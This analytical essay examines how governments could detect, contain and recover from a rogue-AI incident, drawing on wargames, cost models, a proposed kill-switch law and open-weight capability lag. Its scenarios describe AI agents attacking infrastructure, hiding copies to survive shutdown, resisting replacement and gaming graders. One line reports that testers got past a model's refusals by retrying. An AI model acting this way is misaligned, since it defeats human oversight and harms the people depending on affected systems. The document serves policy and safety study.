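In 2025 the research organisation RAND ran a role-playing exercise on a version of this decision in which much more was at stake. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, each about two hours long. The players took the roles of the cabinet members and senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33.

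In the first half, someone has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from abroad. The players have to advise the president without knowing who is responsible.

The second half takes place a week later. The players now learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows what they want, and they don't communicate.

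What the players wanted to do in the first half depended mostly on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to forestall China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. |

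The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Wrongly blaming China for a rogue AI's actions would therefore waste time and could make an enemy of the country whose help mattered most. A rogue system that understood this would have a good reason to plant evidence against China.

The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. When they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

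In every run, players doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Once they knew about the rogue agents, they wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the communication networks needed to organise any response. Players in two runs disagreed about whether ordinary people should smash machines that might be dangerous.

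Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. But the designers had written that spread into the story, so the exercise is no evidence that real agents could do the same. It also can't show whether officials would identify the attacker in time, because the organisers told the players the answer after a week. In a real crisis, the answer might take a month, or the first confident answer might be wrong. Smith and colleagues are considering future runs in which players can analyse the attack quickly, which would help show how useful a fast answer is.

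### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

Players had no such trouble recognising the danger in another exercise, held in Washington and based on AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others about AI companies that automate their own research. According to one participant, the room was full of prominent AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI in the game went rogue so openly that the players agreed to shut down AI internationally and unplugged the servers.

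The players still lost. They took a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped them fight it. In the discussion at the end, most of them thought the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find some way to rebuild its power.

So people can recognise a rogue AI, take drastic action and still leave a copy behind. However, the players decided the result by discussion, with no real AI system trying to hide from them. The result depends on their view that a superintelligence on a few computers could beat a world that was looking for it. Someone who thinks such a system would be almost helpless without data centres could have scored the same game as a narrow win for humanity.

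Role-plays like these are good for finding gaps in a plan, such as the lack of a secure government telephone line or of a way to check for surviving copies. They don't show how likely such a gap is to make the plan fail. Players may also order shutdowns more readily than real officials would, because their orders don't cut power to real hospitals.

### When does a shutdown pay?

Real officials who mistake the start of a takeover for an isolated incident will delete the copies of the AI they can see and stop there while the rest of the attempt continues. If they instead shut down vital systems over an isolated incident, they may do most of the damage themselves. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that many businesses now depend on AI models and could have their work disrupted overnight.

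An example with invented figures shows how to weigh these errors. Suppose officials can choose a limited response, which deletes the visible copies of the AI, or a drastic one, which shuts down networks and data centres in many countries for two weeks. The shutdown costs $1.2 trillion, about what the world would lose if a quarter of its output stopped for that long. A successful takeover costs $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world output. If the incident is the start of a takeover attempt, the attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding against the limited response and a 20% chance against the drastic one.

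The table gives the average cost in each case. It leaves out the damage already done, which is the same whatever the officials choose.

| | The incident is isolated | The incident starts a takeover attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Limited response | $0 | $50 trillion |
| Drastic response | $1.2 trillion | $21.2 trillion |

Let *p* be the chance that a takeover attempt has begun. On average, the limited response costs 50*p* trillion dollars and the shutdown costs 1.2 + 20*p* trillion, so the shutdown is cheaper when *p* is above 4%.

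More generally, if a shutdown costs *C*, a takeover costs *V* and the shutdown reduces the chance of a takeover by *d*, it pays when

*p* > *C* / (*V* × *d*).

The answer is very sensitive to these inputs:

| Assumption | Drastic action pays above |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 4% |
| The shutdown reduces the chance of takeover only from 50% to 45% | 24% |
| The shutdown lasts ten weeks and costs $6 trillion | 20% |
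| Takeover kills everyone, at $10 million per life | 0.005% |

If a takeover would kill everyone, a one-in-20,000 chance of one is enough to justify the shutdown. But governments that followed this rule would shut down the world's networks over nearly every serious AI incident. Even if each shutdown had a 4% chance of being necessary, 24 out of 25 would be mistakes, at a total cost of about $29 trillion. Officials would probably refuse to order another shutdown long before the twenty-fifth, and a rogue system could exploit their reluctance. The table does not account for this effect of false alarms.

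Some takeover attempts may already be decisive by the time anyone sees them. A shutdown can't help in those cases, so the more common they are, the smaller *d* becomes and the higher the threshold rises. So someone who thinks the first visible incident would nearly always come too late has less reason to order a shutdown than someone who thinks people would still have a good chance of winning.

Officials can also wait for more evidence. Suppose they use the limited response for a week while investigators find out for certain what is happening. The delay gives the system time to prepare, so a takeover attempt would succeed 30% of the time despite a shutdown. The expected loss from waiting is 31.2*p*, because officials order the shutdown only if they need it. This is lower than the expected loss from shutting everything down at once unless *p* is above about 11%. If the investigators recognise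 only half of all real takeover attempts, and officials do nothing more about the others, that threshold falls to about 6%. Better investigators can therefore help officials avoid an unnecessary shutdown as well as recognise when one is needed.

Cheap measures are much easier to justify. If isolating a few suspect data centres costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of a takeover from 50% to 40%, it is worth doing whenever *p* is above 0.2%. This supports the RAND players' preference for steps that make sense whoever is responsible.

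Gruetzemacher similarly thinks people should take drastic measures once an incident's damage is of about the same order as the damage the measures would cause. This works badly if officials count only the damage so far rather than the damage they expect, because a system that is quietly collecting passwords may have done almost none yet. In the example, a 4% chance of a takeover attempt makes the expected avoidable loss equal to the cost of the shutdown, even if Monday's incident cost only a few million dollars.

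### Contain first, neutralise second

Officials can stop an AI system without knowing what it wants. Gruetzemacher splits the response into two steps, containment and then neutralisation. Containment cuts off what the system needs to run and act in the world: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. It can succeed even if the system survives, as long as the system can no longer operate freely. Neutralisation then removes the threat, and people should finish it before they lift the containment. Otherwise the system regains its earlier position, and it may have learned from its failed attempt.

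Responders can cut off a server before they know whether they face an accident or a system that is resisting them, but they eventually have to decide which it is, because the two call for different measures. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. For a system that is resisting, he recommends increasingly severe measures, each requiring approval from a higher authority, and none relaxed until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

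If responders mistook a hostile AI for a software fault, a circuit breaker that resets after an hour would give the AI its servers back, while the opposite mistake could keep hospitals offline for weeks. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of his framework, although he says the most extreme shutdowns require very high confidence, which people may not be able to get quickly. As a partial remedy, he proposes restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until the checks are complete.

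In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. Grounds for an order include a model that sabotages its own shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, or does at least $100 million of damage or kills at least ten people through unintended behaviour. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger.

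In RAND's exercise, the attack on Los Angeles killed more than enough people to justify an order. But officials could not have used the law until they knew that an AI system was responsible, which took a week. They would also have needed to know which company's model it was. A company can shut down agents on its own computers, as OpenAI did in July, but an order to the developer does little to stop a copy running on stolen servers. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that people would have to find all of the AI before switching it off.

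In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), policy analyst Adam Thierer says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately in an emergency, and far more likely to misuse it. He seems right about speed if officials still have to identify the attacker. The bill might help more with identification than with the shutdown, because it would require companies to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators could study afterwards.

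Narrower shutdown switches would make mistaken shutdowns less disruptive. Axios describes a product from Salesforce-owned MuleSoft that lets an operator stop one request, one agent or everything in a company's account by blocking the credentials the agents need. An operator who is only slightly worried can stop a single agent without halting the whole business.

### Drastic options

None of these switches would be much use once a hostile system had spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three options that the United States could then carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND who also worked on its exercise, assumes that the system is an imminent threat to people everywhere.

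The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. The effect on data centres is very uncertain because their walls would weaken the pulse. Vermeer estimates that it might take about 150 explosions to cover even a tenth of the Earth's land. The explosions could also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war and fire back.

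Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. The world has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, over a thousand exchange points where networks meet, and many private and satellite links. Closing the busiest connections would slow the AI's spread, but the AI might find other routes. A shutdown also wouldn't delete any copies of the AI, and the people hunting for them would have to coordinate without the internet.

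He thinks specialised AI tools are somewhat more likely to work, although nobody has built them for this purpose. One kind would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue system and delete them. The hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal computing power from scattered devices. But a hunter restricted enough for people to trust may be too weak to win, and a less restricted one could become a second rogue system.

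Vermeer concludes that these tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide. In the decision table, they have a high cost and an uncertain, perhaps small, effect on the chance of a takeover. Suppose electromagnetic pulses cost $30 trillion and reduced that chance by ten percentage points. If a takeover is counted as a $100 trillion loss, the pulses would save $10 trillion on average, which is less than their cost, even if officials were certain that a takeover had begun. They could make sense only if a takeover would be far worse than that, for example if it would cause extinction.

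He expects more from regional and national measures that governments have agreed on in advance. Preparation can also reduce the harm a shutdown does. Gruetzemacher wants reserves of food and protected supplies of medicine and power, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people can live through it. If preparations halved the harm from the two-week shutdown in the example, it would be worth ordering at a 2% chance of a takeover attempt instead of 4%.

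The order of these steps also matters. The players in the AI 2027 exercise unplugged every AI and then had none left to send after the one that had escaped. A plan to keep some AIs running on isolated computers might have avoided this, if people had good reason to trust them.

### Living with a system that nobody can remove

People can contain an AI system without neutralising it. They would then have stopped the worst of the damage, but the system would still exist and might still control something valuable. Humans would share power with the system by confining it or reaching a compromise, a stalemate that Carlsmith considers dire.

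Responders could confine the system by keeping the containment in place permanently. For example, Gruetzemacher suggests they could restore power but leave the networks disconnected. He expects the system to keep quiet, which would make reconnecting them very tempting. Replacing all the network and computing equipment could give people nearly complete confidence, but he doubts they would do so unless the disaster had nearly destroyed humanity.

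Whether to replace the equipment or keep the system confined depends on how likely the system is to break out. Suppose replacement costs $5 trillion and confinement costs $200 billion a year. If the system has a 3% chance each year of breaking out and causing a $100 trillion takeover, the expected cost of confinement is $3.2 trillion a year, and replacement pays for itself in less than two years. If the chance is only 0.1% a year, replacement takes about 17 years to pay for itself, and many governments would put it off. But small yearly risks add up, and a 3% yearly chance becomes a 60% chance of a breakout within 30 years.

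A compromise would need a system that people can bargain with. Players in the RAND exercise wanted to know what the rogue agents were after and how to talk to them, but the agents never made contact. Even if they had, one copy might have been unable to speak for the others, or might have kept its promises only until it was stronger. People could make a bargain safer by keeping some way to punish the system for breaking the agreement, such as control of the electricity supply. They would have to keep this ability for as long as the system existed, while AI in general probably became more capable.

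An incident that ends with the system keeping some of its gains isn't isolated. It isn't decisive either if people could still remove the system, even with terrible losses. When officials decide whether to reconnect the networks, they may not know that they are sharing power with the system, because a system that has gone quiet would look the same to them as one they had deleted.

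## How long would a contained incident leave for correction?

Suppose responders have deleted every copy of the system that caused a trillion-dollar incident. Other models may have the same fault because they were trained in similar ways, and developers are probably already working on more capable ones. The time for correction runs out once a system with the same fault is running and is capable enough to win, even if it runs only in a developer's own tests. People might still find and remove that system, but they could no longer count on surviving if it acted first.

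People still have time to make corrections if a more capable model arrives without the fault. They also have time if another copy of the failed system arrives, provided that they can beat it again, though that might cost them another trillion dollars.

The company whose agent blocked payments in sixty countries to avoid being replaced might remove it and restore the network, and the agent might have gained nothing. But if training had rewarded the agent for staying in use, other agents from its developer, or from rivals that used similar methods, may also resist replacement. The incident would then be over but not isolated, because its cause would remain. To correct the problem, developers would have to find out what went wrong in training, check their other models, and retrain or withdraw the faulty ones.

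### How soon could a stronger system appear?

That depends on how close the failed system came to winning. Let *G* be the improvement in capability that a system would have needed to win, and let *g* be how much the best systems improve each month. If the leading developers carry on without fixing the fault, the window lasts

*G* / *g* months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro just over 159 in April 2026, a rise of about 1.1 points a month. If a system would have to score 8 points higher to win, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a contained incident would leave about seven months for correction at that rate.

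The leading developers might stop after such a disaster, but others could still catch up. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be the hardest to stop. If these models are *L* months behind and keep improving at the same pace, the window lasts *G*/*g* + *L*. This is longer than the lag alone because an open-weight model that only matched the failed system could repeat the disaster but would presumably lose again.

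Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed one, rather than close enough that the difference could be chance.

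In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model at its release.

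Later figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka counts the days since closed models first reached the same score as open-weight models.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
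| AISI | Hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports estimates that Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open-weight models, are up to nine months behind. The United States has made it harder for them to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). On one widely used index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the leading closed model scores 65. That gap is compatible with a lag of only 93 days if the closed models have improved a great deal since the start of September.

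Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and closed developers don't always release their best models. Holding back models makes the lag longer, but it could also shorten the window for correction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased model, so when a disaster happens, another company might already be testing a much more capable system than the one that failed.

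With *g* at 1.1 points a month, the window would be roughly as follows:

| Improvement needed to win | Leading developers carry on | They stop, and open-weight models are 4 months behind | They stop, and open-weight models are 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 8 points | 7 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 16 points | 15 months | 19 months | 24 months |

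These times are illustrative because nobody knows what score a system would need to take over the world, or whether test scores measure the right abilities. The times in the last two columns may be too short, because developers who learn from the leaders' models would have less to copy once the leaders stopped. Those in the second column may be too long if AI speeds up AI research. At twice the pace, an 8-point improvement would take less than four months.

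### Recalls, laws and treaties

People have responded to past disasters at very different speeds:

| Disaster | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | US regulators ground the aircraft | 3 days |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A treaty on reporting nuclear accidents takes effect | 6 months |
| Enron's bankruptcy, 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts | 8 months |
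| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act on banking | 22 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants takes effect | 10½ years |

If the window is seven months, a recall or an emergency law could easily come in time, but most of the other responses would come too late. Chernobyl is the closest match in size, since Carlsmith's figure for its cost is about three quarters of the trillion-dollar threshold. After Chernobyl, governments took six months to agree to warn each other about future accidents, but a treaty on preventing them took more than ten years to come into force.

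The Boeing case is less reassuring than the three-day response suggests. An earlier 737 MAX had crashed in October 2018, and regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, more than four months later. The United States did not clear it to fly again for another 20 months. Boeing and its regulators could safely take that long to fix the aircraft because it stayed on the ground. A pause in AI development would also give people time to fix problems, but only if it covered every developer close to building a system that could seize power.

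Regulators also knew where every 737 MAX was, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model, because people can keep copies on private computers. They can also remove the safeguards. For this reason, AISI describes the risk of misuse as irreversible. Its testers got past the occasional refusals of one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by retrying a few times.

Rules may not cover open models at all. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Restricting open models would also hurt defenders, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fight off OpenAI's agents in July.

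Governments seem able to slow AI developers down by limiting their access to chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. Such limits could leave more time for correction, and governments can tighten them faster than they can negotiate a treaty. But the effect wears off as models become more efficient. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best systems from at most a year earlier.

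### Would a disaster lead to correction?

Carlsmith thinks people might well do enough after a contained incident. He expects serious incidents to set off "corrective feedback loops", in which companies recall products, governments pass laws and make agreements, and developers change how they work. A frightening enough failure might lead to worldwide bans on some automated systems, which nobody would seriously consider in calmer times. He credits Garfinkel with the point that some decisions, such as product recalls, can be quick.

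He adds that people have held back from powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents helped turn the United States and other countries away from nuclear power, perhaps more than was good for them. Nuclear weapons have also spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

Nuclear power was probably easier to give up than advanced AI would be. A country that closed its reactors could burn coal or gas instead, and it didn't have to worry, as a country giving up advanced AI might, that rivals would soon surpass it in military strategy. Even so, Germany's exit was slow. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it shut its oldest reactors within about a week, but the last ones ran until 2023.

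One of Carlsmith's three doubts about relying on warning shots is that noticing a problem doesn't solve it, since developers might train away only the behaviour they saw. A trillion-dollar disaster would bring far more money and attention to the problem, but that may not produce a solution within seven months if the problem is hard.

Another concern is that more capable systems will show fewer faults whether or not anyone has fixed those faults. The months after the incident might be quiet only because the remaining systems had become more careful, and politicians could easily mistake the quiet for the end of the emergency.

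He also expects some developers to continue, because they think the risk is small or will accept it for profit or power. He finds it plausible that nearly all careful developers will eventually know that existing agents would seek power in some situations, and that people will use those agents anyway. If safer methods cost more or produce weaker systems, people who rely on safer AI to defend themselves against less safe AI will be at a disadvantage.

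Carlsmith compares AI to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and scientists began to agree about it in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, the problem was still getting worse. He admits that AI could do harm much faster and more directly, and that it might be easier to see who was responsible. A contained disaster would differ from slow warming in all of these ways, so the comparison seems to fit the years before such a disaster better than the months after it. But the comparison does support his last doubt, since many of the countries and companies that kept emitting knew what they were doing.

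OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is mixed evidence. It paused some of its work after its agents misbehaved and shelved a model that didn't stay within its limits, but it released a successor in November. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the new model still seems "pretty misaligned" and is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. The July agents were also preoccupied with a grader. This is one user's judgement, and the incidents did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, so all this is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do after a real catastrophe.

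### A checklist for warning shots

In 2026, researchers who want to halt work on more general AI drew up a checklist for whether a warning shot will lead to effective action. The warning shot has to happen, and early enough for people to respond. People should feel its effects, and it should be sudden, because they get used to gradual change. It should also surprise them enough to change their minds. They then have to blame AI, turn against its further development, and have a suitable policy ready to adopt.

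An AI-made pandemic would be sudden and visceral, but its origin might never be clear, and people might want more AI to help develop vaccines. Attacks on power or water supplies might lead governments to buy AI for defence. The checklist concludes that there may quite plausibly be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response.

The payments case does somewhat better. Suppose engineers need five weeks to restore the network, at a cost of more than a trillion dollars, and then permanently remove the agent.

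| Condition | The payments incident |
|---|---|
| Timely | Unclear. It depends on how much more capable a system would have to be to win. |
| Visceral | Yes. Shops can't take cards and people don't get their wages. |
| Sudden | Yes. Payments stop within minutes. |
| Unexpected | Mostly. People already know that agents break rules, but not on this scale. |
| Blamed on AI | Probably, if the agent's records survive. The company might prefer to call it a software fault. |
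| Backlash | Unclear. People might demand limits on AI, or only cash reserves and a second payment network. |
| Response ready | Partly. Lawmakers have drafted powers to shut down a dangerous model, but the agent is already gone. |

The last two conditions look weakest. A second payment network would make the next outage much less damaging, and voters might reasonably consider the problem solved, but the network would not stop other agents from resisting replacement. A policy prepared in advance would have to cover models that were trained similarly but haven't yet done anything wrong, and their developers would object for that reason.

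The checklist sets a high bar because its creators want a halt to frontier development. Someone who thinks better training and inspections would be enough could count a much milder backlash as a success. A strongly met condition can also make up for a weak one. A trillion-dollar loss might produce a response even if nobody was very surprised, and lawmakers can write a policy in a few weeks if frightened enough, as they did after September 11.

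### When a disaster makes the next one easier

A contained disaster can also shorten the window for correction. It may leave governments short of money, networks half repaired and the public distrustful of official advice, which could lower the capability a later system needs to win. If the improvement needed fell from 8 points to 5, the window would shrink from about seven months to four and a half. The people best able to investigate the fault might spend much of that time rebuilding whatever broke, while rival developers continued their work.

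Some disasters would also slow AI development. If the incident destroyed data centres or stopped chip factories, new models might take much longer to train, and the window for correction could even grow. The payments incident would probably slow development very little, because it would hurt shops and households far more than a developer with a half-finished model and plenty of cash.

A published fix for a security flaw can also help attackers, who can study it to learn what the flaw was and then use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release. After a large incident, thousands of organisations would be repairing their systems at once, and many would be slow. One critic of open-weight releases told The Next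 Web that hospitals can't change their practices within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

The disruption may also lead other misaligned systems to stop waiting and seek power, as in Christiano's scenario. Such a correlated failure might begin weeks after responders contain the first system.

Correction can also shorten the time available. If governments announce that they will inspect every large model in three months and retrain the faulty ones, a faulty system that would otherwise have waited may act before the inspection. Inspectors could avoid this by starting without notice, or by having developers suspend the most capable systems before any announcement. Both are hard to arrange across many companies and countries, and harder if the officials involved use those same systems to write their plans.
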